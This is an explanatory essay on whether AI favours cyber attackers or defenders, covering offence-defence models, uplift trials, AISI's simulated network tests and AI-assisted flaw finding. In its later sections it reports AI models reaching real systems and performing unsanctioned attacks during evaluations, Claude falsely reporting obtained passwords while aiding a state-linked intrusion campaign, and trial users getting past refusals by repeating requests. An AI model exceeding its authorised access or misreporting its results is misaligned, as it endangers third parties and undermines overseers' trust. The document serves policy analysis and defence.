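Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce their pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops nearly all attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find at least one point that the defender has left exposed.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at some point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

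Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose 100 missiles approach a ship, which fires one interceptor at each, and every interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, ten missiles get through. With 1,000 missiles and 1,000 interceptors, 100 get through, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides scale up equally. To keep the number at ten, the ship would need 2,000 interceptors, two for each missile. In principle, a ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way long before that.

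A patch costs almost nothing to copy, while each interceptor has to be built separately and can be used only once. Where defence depends on physical production, more spending on both sides may therefore favour the attacker for much longer. Vaccines fall in between. Each dose protects one person, but the population is limited, so full coverage is possible if factories can make the doses before the disease has spread. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks and phishing for later work, so their result is not evidence that defence eventually wins in either.

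The pattern is also less reassuring when a single success is catastrophic. Lohn includes needing only one success among the attacker's basic advantages, and it matters more for larger targets. In a system with 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the expected number of unfixed flaws the attacker holds falls from 250 to about ten as both sides improve from 50% to 99%. That is a large improvement if each flaw leads to a separate small theft. But the chance that the attacker holds at least one is still over 99.9%, so if any one of them would let the attacker shut down a national power grid, the defender has gained almost nothing. To get the chance below 10%, the defender would have to fix about 99.99% of the flaws.

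An attack often needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, for example, used four zero-days. If an attack on the ten-flaw program needs two unfixed flaws, the attacker's chances in the table fall from 61%, 94%, 61% and 9% to 23%, 76%, 23% and 0.4%. They still rise and then fall, but they end much lower. Adding layers of protection, so that no single flaw gives an attacker everything, may therefore protect the defender more than another round of searching for flaws.

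### A dangerous transition

If attackers and defenders both go from finding few flaws to finding nearly all of them, they pass through a middle stage where attackers do best. Defence can do worse for years and still win in the end. In a passage about Mythos Preview quoted on the web page *AI & Security*, Anthropic similarly wrote that the advantage would go to whichever side got the most out of such tools, and that in the short term "this could be attackers" if AI companies released them carelessly.

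The model can't show how long the transition will last, because it treats the contest as a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect, but have not shown, that the pattern would hold over several rounds. It is also hard to tell which side of the peak a given program is on, because nobody knows how many flaws it has, as the Firefox searches showed. Governments seem to think the dangerous part of the transition is close. Aspen Digital reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called on companies to act within months, not years.

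Slowing AI down for everyone wouldn't remove the peak. A slowdown before the middle would postpone the danger, which is useful if defenders spend the time on repairs, but a slowdown in the middle could prolong it. Raising d without raising a, above all by getting patches installed faster, and reducing the number of flaws before software ships are more reliable options. If the program had two flaws instead of ten, the attacker's chance at the worst point would be 44% instead of 94%.

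A bad transition also matters more when the harm can't be undone. A clinic can restore locked files from backups, but if a gang has copied patients' records, no later patch will get them back.

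## How to tell which domains favour attackers

Whether a kind of misuse favours attackers depends a lot on factors such as how easily defenders can fix the weakness it exploits. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but it is much harder to stop people trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Criminals exploited that trust when they faked a chief executive's voice to trick a company into sending them money. A few simple questions can identify such differences without a full estimate of the costs to attackers and defenders.

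### When knowledge helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research that people could misuse helps defenders more than attackers. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders need to study a threat to counter it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that holding the model back was futile.

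Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software flaws but may fail elsewhere. They start with what each side would have known anyway, since publishing a discovery gives attackers little if they would soon make it themselves, and gives defenders little if they already know about the danger. They reject the excuse, which researchers sometimes give, that another group is about to publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. AI companies that justify a release by pointing to their rivals' next one could ask themselves the same question.

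How well each side can use the knowledge also matters. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A research paper leaves its reader with a lot of work to do, but an AI model can supply much of the skill as well as the knowledge. Releasing a model therefore probably extends the zone to far less skilled people on both sides. Some knowledge also helps one side more than the other. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but not a bunker to protect against one.

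Finally, defenders need a fix and a way to distribute it. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

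Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. This seems right on average, although some habits are easier to change than others. A company can require staff to call back before paying anyone, while a whole population can't easily learn to distrust every voice it hears.

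A developer who releases a model can also do things that the publisher of a paper cannot, such as monitor how people use it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six factors that affect whether an AI system helps attack or defence more: what it can do, who can use it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and legal setting. They split each factor in two. Capability, for example, has breadth (how many subjects the system can handle) and depth (how well it handles them).

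The list is a good guide to what developers and governments can change, but it can't show which side leads. When Corsi and colleagues apply it to disinformation, many of the factors help both sides. If people can easily modify a model, for example, propagandists can strip out its safeguards and defenders can quickly update their detectors. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring them, and Corsi and colleagues leave developing measurable indicators to future research. They also treat society as a whole as the defender, which would hide the difference between a clinic and a bank.

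### Seven questions

The questions below are mostly about the domain rather than the AI system. Answering them, like estimating the cost ratio, requires specifying an attacker, target and goal.

1. How fast does a fix reach everyone, compared with how fast the attack spreads? Malicious software can cross the world in hours, while a power plant may wait months for a planned shutdown before it installs a patch. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), some infrastructure software stays unpatched for years or even decades, for instance because its developer has gone out of business.
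2. Is one miss enough? A bank that misses one forged cheque in a hundred loses the value of that cheque. A country that stops 99 travellers with a contagious disease and misses the hundredth may get an epidemic anyway.
3. What does each attempt cost each side? Suppose a fraudster spends $10 on sending 10,000 emails, and one recipient in a hundred spends half a minute wondering whether the message is real. That uses up 50 minutes, worth $25 at $30 an hour, even if nobody falls for it.
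4. Can defenders inspect the target first? A bank can hire locksmiths to test a new vault before it puts any money inside. Doctors can't test their patients' immune systems against a virus that doesn't exist yet.
5. Can defenders detect the attack and identify the attacker? Sometimes detection is enough, as when a bank notices a strange purchase and blocks the card without ever learning who stole it. A fire is easy to notice too, but by then the house is burning and the arsonist may be gone.
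6. Do those who could defend have a reason to pay? If criminals take over home security cameras and use them to overwhelm somebody else's website, the cameras' owners may never notice. They have little reason to pay more for a secure camera, so manufacturers have little reason to make one.
7. Can the harm be undone? A card company can refund a fraudulent purchase, but nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic.

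Drones over airports, one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, have some features that favour attackers and others that favour defenders. No patch exists, so each airport has to buy and install its own equipment. One drone can close a runway, and it may cost a few hundred dollars, while Heathrow and Gatwick have spent millions on stopping them. The airport can inspect its own grounds, but a drone can arrive along too many paths to block, and staff may see it without ever finding the pilot. However, an airport loses money whenever it closes, so it has a good reason to pay for defences, and flights resume once the drone has gone.

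Most of these answers favour the attacker, but a single answer can outweigh the rest, so counting them isn't enough. If the drone were carrying explosives towards a full aircraft, only the last answer would change, but the problem would be far more serious. The answers also suggest where an AI model might help. For example, it could learn to tell drones from birds on a radar screen, but people would still have to install the radar.

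### What each kind of evidence misses

An airport's managers can answer most of these questions by inspecting the airport, but people assessing AI misuse often have to rely on trials, contests, records of past incidents or expert opinion.

Uplift trials measure only how much AI helps attackers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

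However, the AI group got further at nearly every stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trial also can't show how much AI would help an expert, or what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do for anyone.

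Other trials have different limitations. In the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the task, which left little room for AI to help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and computer tasks. Such tests are easier to run, but someone who answers correctly may still fail in the laboratory. Researchers also can't recruit terrorists, so according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, they have to assume which traits of real attackers matter most.

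Contests between AI agents also include a defender, but the organisers choose the target, the goal and the time limit. Of the 23 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, 12 were draws, mostly because neither side captured anything. The results might have been quite different with more time or a stronger model. A contest on two machines also can't show how long a thousand hospitals would take to install a patch, and the attacking agent can't give up and look for an easier victim, as a real gang would.

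Incident records show what attackers have done to real victims, but most harm never gets into them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States will probably pass all three stages, but slow, diffuse harm to people in a remote region probably won't. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, similarly acknowledges that incident databases rely on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

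Even for ordinary crime, reported losses can be far lower than estimated losses. Reported losses from scams have reached a record $15.9 billion, while estimates run to more than $500 billion a year, according to Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *‘What a fool I was’*. Some of the gap may exist because the figures cover different countries. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the total by 20%, the extra $100 billion would be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Repeating the same victim surveys every year would reveal a change more reliably than comparing separate estimates, but would not show its cause. For a disaster that has never happened, such as a pandemic started with AI's help, there are no past cases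 to count, whether the risk is tiny or large.

Expert judgement can cover things that haven't happened yet, but experts disagree. The US National Academies concluded in a 2026 rapid expert consultation that advances in AI would probably favour cyber attackers in the near term, partly because AI can compress attackers' work into fewer steps. Maschmeyer (2026) argued in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that AI would probably help defence more, because it is good at detection and bad at deception. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by measuring how long AI agents can stay hidden in a well-monitored network.

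More formal methods make disagreements easier to see but don't remove them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 security experts to estimate how AI would change one type of ransomware attack, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates, discussed them and then gave new ones. They still differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a given step would succeed. (This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.)

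Experts who understand both AI and the domain in question are scarce and expensive, so participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using AI models to simulate them. When Murray and colleagues tried this, the simulated experts' probability estimates were similar to those of human experts, but their estimates of increases in quantities were often much smaller. The simulated estimates were also stated with more certainty, which is not a reason to trust them more.

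### Which domain to defend first

The domain that favours attackers most isn't necessarily the one to defend first. Fake product reviews probably favour attackers heavily, since a model can write one in seconds and a shop has to work much harder to catch it, but most do little damage. In other domains the damage could be severe, but a model may not be able to help much in time.

Estimating the expected harm in each domain helps to compare them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates this by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. Suppose domain A has one attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success and 10,000 units of harm if it succeeds. Its expected harm is 100 units a year. If domain B has 4,000 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and 0.1 units of harm per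 success, its expected harm is 40 units a year.

Now suppose there is only enough money for one project that uses an AI model for defence. In A, the project would halve the harm if it finished in time, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of finishing before attackers can use a comparable model. On average, it removes 5% of the harm, or 5 units. In B, the project removes 50%, or 20 units. B should come first, although A is two and a half times as dangerous.

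| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100 | 40 |
| Share that model-aided defence removes in time | 5% | 50% |
| Harm removed | 5 | 20 |
| Harm remaining if the project goes ahead | 95 | 20 |

This ranking applies only to this tool. If keeping the most dangerous abilities away from the public would prevent 30% of attempts in either domain, it would remove 30 units of harm from A and only 12 from B, so restriction should start with A. A may also need physical defences that take years to build, such as better ventilation if the danger is an airborne disease. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly recommends spreading dual-use technology widely where it favours defence, and withholding it where it favours offence and the harm could be catastrophic. A general-purpose model can meet both conditions at once, so its developer may have to offer its help with B while withholding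 its help with A.

Doing B first doesn't excuse neglecting A. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), better defences could solve the problem of catastrophic misuse only if they worked in every relevant domain, so that they could block all weapons of mass destruction, which seems unlikely. This is a good objection to relying on defence alone, but it doesn't justify spending the project's money on A, where it would do a quarter as much good as in B.

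### Are the scores just guesswork?

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers. Anterola and colleagues could put rough figures on cyberattacks but found the evidence on biology too thin to support a threshold. Even for cyberattacks, they describe their success rates, attack volumes and estimated effects of restricting access as their own illustrative assumptions. The share of harm that a defence would remove may be the hardest number to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is little concrete evidence on how well measures to make society more resilient work against AI-enabled harm.

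A rough estimate can be enough to answer a question if the answer is the same across the whole plausible range. Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to a model that can carry out a complete network intrusion would add more than $1 billion a year to expected harm. The figure stayed above $1 billion whether they put the annual cost of existing cybercrime at $100 billion or $1 trillion, though that tests only one of their assumptions. Their conclusion about whether access for vetted users would be safe enough depended more on the numbers they chose, so it deserves much less trust.

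In the example, B's project removes four times as much harm as A's, so B stays first unless the ratio between the two estimates is off by more than a factor of four. That margin might be enough when A and B are both kinds of online fraud, but it probably isn't when A is a rare catastrophe, because A's expected harm could easily be ten times the estimate. If it were 1,000 units, removing 5% would prevent 50, and A would come first.

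When the ranking is this fragile, it makes sense to spend some of the money finding out which estimate is wrong, perhaps with a small trial of the defence in A. Anyone who divides a budget between A and B is already guessing, even if they don't write the guess down. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but published them so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

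## Computer security: where attackers lead and where they do not

The balance between attackers and defenders differs across computer security. When Google finds a flaw in its own browser, it can write a patch and send it to most users automatically. A small factory may run its machines with a controller whose maker closed years ago, so nobody will patch it. A model that finds flaws helps Google a great deal and the factory hardly at all, but it can help criminals attack both. The balance also varies within a single attack, because an intruder has to get through several stages and AI helps more with some than with others.

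### The stages of an attack

Suppose a gang wants to steal a clinic's patient records. Security specialists divide an attack like this into seven stages, which they call the kill chain. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, searched research papers and reports of real attacks for signs of AI at each stage. The table sets their findings beside some ways the clinic could use AI itself. (AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, groups defensive uses into making systems harder to break into, detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them.)

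| Stage | What the gang does | Attackers' use of AI by 2025 | How AI could help the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns what software and staff the clinic has | Some real attacks | Find systems that needn't be on the internet |
| Weaponisation | Finds a flaw and prepares a way to use it | Some real attacks, mostly simple ones | Find the flaw first |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the clinic, perhaps by email | Some real attacks | Flag suspicious messages |
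| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to get in | Some real attacks | Get patches installed sooner |
| Installation | Leaves software behind so that it can return | Some real attacks, but surviving a restart only in research | Notice unfamiliar programs |
| Command and control | Directs that software from outside and gains wider access | Mostly research | Notice unusual logins |
| Actions on objectives | Copies the records | Large-scale use | Cut off the affected computers |

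The entry for the last stage is hard to interpret because most reports describe the damage without explaining how the attackers reached that stage. Guo and colleagues found that most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations, while criminals were already using AI to deceive people on a large scale. Defenders used AI to detect threats but seldom to repair flaws. Guo and colleagues expected attackers to gain more in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

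That forecast may still be right, but the evidence behind it is old. It drew on tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could exploit flaws about as well as a practitioner but not as well as an expert. The forecast also left out flaws in cryptography, on the view that they were beyond AI. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by the AI testing company Irregular, describes an expert-level task that requires forging digital signatures, and reports that such tasks were at the limit of what frontier models could do "until recently".

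An attack can fail at any stage, which helps the defender. If the gang has an 80% chance of getting through each of the seven stages, the whole attack succeeds about 21% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 95%, the attack succeeds about 70% of the time. But if the clinic then learns to catch the gang 90% of the time at one stage, the attack succeeds only about 7% of the time.

Lohn collected nine arguments that computer security favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers. One argument for defenders is that attackers must get through all of a target's defences, and one for attackers is that they need only one success. Both are true in the example, though they seem to contradict each other. The gang has to pass every stage to rob a particular clinic, but it doesn't much care which clinic it robs. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, a gang that attacks ten clinics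 has about a 53% chance of getting into at least one.

AI probably affects some of Lohn's remaining factors more than others. Two of the defenders' advantages are that attacks take time and that defenders outnumber attackers. Both matter less if a gang can run hundreds of agents through the night. Defenders also decide what is on their network and can monitor what happens there, and AI should make monitoring cheaper.

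Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy as factors that favour attackers, but describes the factor-by-factor assessments as preliminary. A clinic, for example, can't let an unproven agent disconnect computers during an operation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar point in September 2026. The official warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

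### Contests between agents and a trial with people

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 contests that partly test the claim that AI favours attackers. Defending agents patched flaws more often than attacking agents broke in, but that lead disappeared when defenders also had to keep the service running. Of the 11 contests that had a winner, three were decided by a team capturing data and eight by which team kept its service up more reliably. Hospitals have good reason to worry about this, because a clumsy automatic patch can take down a service just as an attack could.

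Balassone and colleagues present the results as evidence against an attacker advantage and urge defenders to adopt open-source AI tools. Some of the team work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool they tested. The published rates support the narrower conclusion that an agent defending a machine it fully controls did no worse than one attacking from outside.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested people instead. AISI commissioned this randomised trial from the research institute RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a complete chain of tasks. Only half of the participants could use AI models.

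Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them start the attack more than finish it. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

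Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more further requests. The trial's results therefore reflect how the public can use the models, and not only the models' raw ability.

But the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that, as of February 2026, the security tasks models could complete 80% of the time were doubling in length every 4.7 months, measured by how long they take human experts. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. At the faster pace, the tasks would have become about nine times as long between August 2025 and November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with that model.

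### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break through them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Its defences are weak, and its designers planted a route for models to find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

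AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its networks before.

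The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining an initial foothold.

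The result is therefore strong evidence about the later stages of an attack, in which an intruder moves through a network and gains wider access. It is much weaker evidence about getting in from outside, and it doesn't show whether the models could escape notice. But AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this network required. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

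Even so, $168 is less than 2% of the $10,000 that the gang in the earlier example spent on each attempt. A gang would still have to choose a victim, negotiate and launder the money, so its total costs would not fall that far, but they could fall a lot if the technical work had been its main expense.

Real targets can be harder. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges in the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It passed 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model passed any in the top tier.

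### Attacks on real targets

Real intrusions have mostly been less inventive than these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did most of the work, people stepped in at a few decision points, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The group relied mainly on existing hacking tools, and Claude sometimes wrongly reported that it had obtained working passwords.

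In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These cases were not misuse, because the testers had asked the models only to complete an evaluation, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes. But a criminal could direct a model at the same kind of weakness.

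Many criminals don't need new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees good evidence that attackers use AI to improve fraudulent messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack, but little that they routinely use it to create zero-days. Sanabria's best guess is that flaws that are years old still keep them "well fed". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by November 2026 exploitation had not risen with the surge in newly discovered flaws, and attackers' use of old flaws may be part of the reason.

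Counting new flaws is a poor way to measure the danger to an ordinary company, because a gang that gets in through a flaw from 2021 gains nothing from a model that finds another one in 2026. New flaws may be very useful to spies who want to enter a well-kept government network, where the old ones are probably patched.

If ordinary companies closed their old flaws too, criminals would have more reason to look for new ones, and looking is getting cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested publicly available models on a real, critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An early attempt ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI security testing, and a single flaw may not be typical. Finding a flaw is also cheaper than turning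 it into a working attack, and Google can run the same search for the same price as a criminal.

Criminals also do not always need the best model. The index that Sanabria describes, from the consulting firm Booz Allen, includes a test in which models try to take full control of a simulated Windows network. By mid-September 2026, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra did this reliably, and three other models did it occasionally, including GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Booz Allen did not publish the costs, and the test probably had no active defenders.

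### Organisations that patch late or never

Murphy and Stone argue that most discussion of the offence-defence balance applies only to the best-defended companies, such as Google, which invest heavily in security and can quickly adopt new methods. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

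Neglecting security has sometimes been rational, because attacks used to require skilled people at many stages and vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity" and gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which is fairly safe from expert attackers only because they have more valuable victims to pursue.

Cheaper attacks remove that protection. Suppose a dentist's defences are so weak that nearly every attempt would succeed, but a theft would earn a gang only $4,000 on average. The gang leaves the dentist alone if an attempt costs $10,000 but attacks if it costs $2,000, even though nothing about the dentist has changed. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will probably not change what attackers want, but is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

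AI also shortens the time organisations have to patch. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports an NCSC warning that attackers already need only days to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack, and that AI could cut this to hours. Even a company that reliably patches within two weeks could then be open to attack for most of that time. This is why Murphy and Stone think slow organisations must do more than catch up with today's leaders.

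The argument that defence wins once both sides invest enough assumes that organisations will invest, but they may not. Many increase their security spending only after a successful attack. Part of the harm also falls on other people, such as patients whose records a gang has stolen, and the organisation is rarely liable for it.

The surge in attacks may be smaller than Murphy and Stone predict, for two reasons. Small companies benefit automatically when Apple or Google makes its products safer, though many also run software of their own that no outside vendor will patch. Collecting ransoms also still takes people, and the police catch some of them. The police often identify attackers by human habits, such as reusing the same code, so attacks that AI plans and runs may leave fewer clues. Claimed ransomware attacks reached a record in 2026, but AI is only one possible cause. Murphy and Stone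 are more convincing about which organisations will suffer than about how many attacks there will be.

### Where attackers lead today

Large software makers are in the best position to defend themselves. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and fix it before release. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of 2026, according to Martin. AI probably already favours defenders, or soon will, when the flaws are in current, well-maintained software, provided defenders search for them before attackers do and customers get the patches.

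These companies still face patient, well-funded spies. Attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed Microsoft's inadequate security culture. A breach at a company like this can also expose millions of customers.

It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders lead on a network that a skilled team watches day and night, such as a large bank's. The agents that beat Zero Energy never faced such a team. A bank can also use AI to sort through alerts, which may matter more than finding another flaw. Testing the same models against active defenders would help settle the question.

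Attackers clearly lead against organisations that run supported software but install patches late. The remedy exists and often costs little. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. A clinic without security staff can't do that by hand, so it needs automatic updates or an outside firm to manage its computers. Hospitals have more staff, but patching is harder for them because they can't restart the machines on a ward whenever a patch arrives, and a faulty patch could interrupt treatment.

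Attackers have an even more lasting advantage against old equipment that no longer gets patches. A model that finds another flaw in it mainly helps the attacker, since the owner can't repair the code. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to replace such systems instead of relying on patches. Until then, organisations can keep these systems off the internet, which New Zealand's NCSC recommends especially for old and industrial systems.

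Learning how a particular plant works used to be a large part of the effort of sabotaging it, as with Stuxnet. That protection may be weakening now that a model has beaten a simulated industrial system. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 statement from Britain's NCSC, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Replacing a power station's control system can easily take longer than that. The statement blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

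## Using models to find and repair software flaws

AI models can help with almost every step from finding a flaw to installing a patch, but they have sped up some steps far more than others. At the start of November 2026, the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its searches for flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) listed 5,087 reported flaws but only 629 patches. How much a better model helps defenders therefore depends largely on the slow steps.

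### From code to confirmed flaw

Suppose the maker of the hospital records program wants to search its code for flaws before a thief does. It first maps where data comes in from outside, which parts of the code handle patients' records and what an attacker would want. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a tool, Codex Security, that can draft a list of likely targets if the maker has none. The maker's staff still have to correct the draft, because the code won't show that half the hospitals have put the program on the public internet.

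A map of the code helps a model find a flaw more than it helps the model write the fix. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) tested how well a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could locate known faults in the Linux kernel. The model's ten best guesses covered 72% of the faulty locations without a map and 76 to 83% with one, and with a map it processed at least a quarter less text. On a separate test of writing and repairing code, the model solved 49% of the tasks without a map and 44 to 51% with one.

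Next, many agents search different parts of the code at once. They can read it line by line or use older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day, and estimated that the same work would have taken at least several weeks by hand. They also had models search other programs for code similar to publicly known flaws.

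The search produces a list of suspected flaws, many of which aren't real. To confirm one, an agent writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs it on an isolated copy of the program. Engineers call an input that works a reproducer. Requiring a reproducer is a good way to filter out false reports because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

The maker then has to remove duplicates. Twenty agents may describe one flaw in twenty ways, and a single missing check can cause crashes in several places. Models do the first pass, but they miss some duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's count of reported flaws fell in November 2026 mainly because many of the flaws it had already reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

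Severity is harder to judge, since it depends on who can reach the flaw and what they would gain. One test is whether a model can turn the flaw into a working exploit. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built exploits for 948 of them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits for 166 with the same set-up. Anyone who relied on the older model to identify dangerous flaws would have wrongly dismissed hundreds, so a model's failure to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is harmless.

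### Memory errors and missing permission checks

Memory errors are the easiest kind of flaw to confirm. Suppose the records program sets aside room for a 20-character name but never checks the length. If someone enters 30 characters, the last ten overwrite whatever the program has stored next to the name. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the program.

Programmers can detect memory errors automatically by building a test version of the program that stops as soon as it touches memory outside the space it set aside, or memory it has already released. An agent only has to find an input that makes the test version stop. This works whatever the program is for, because no program should make these errors.

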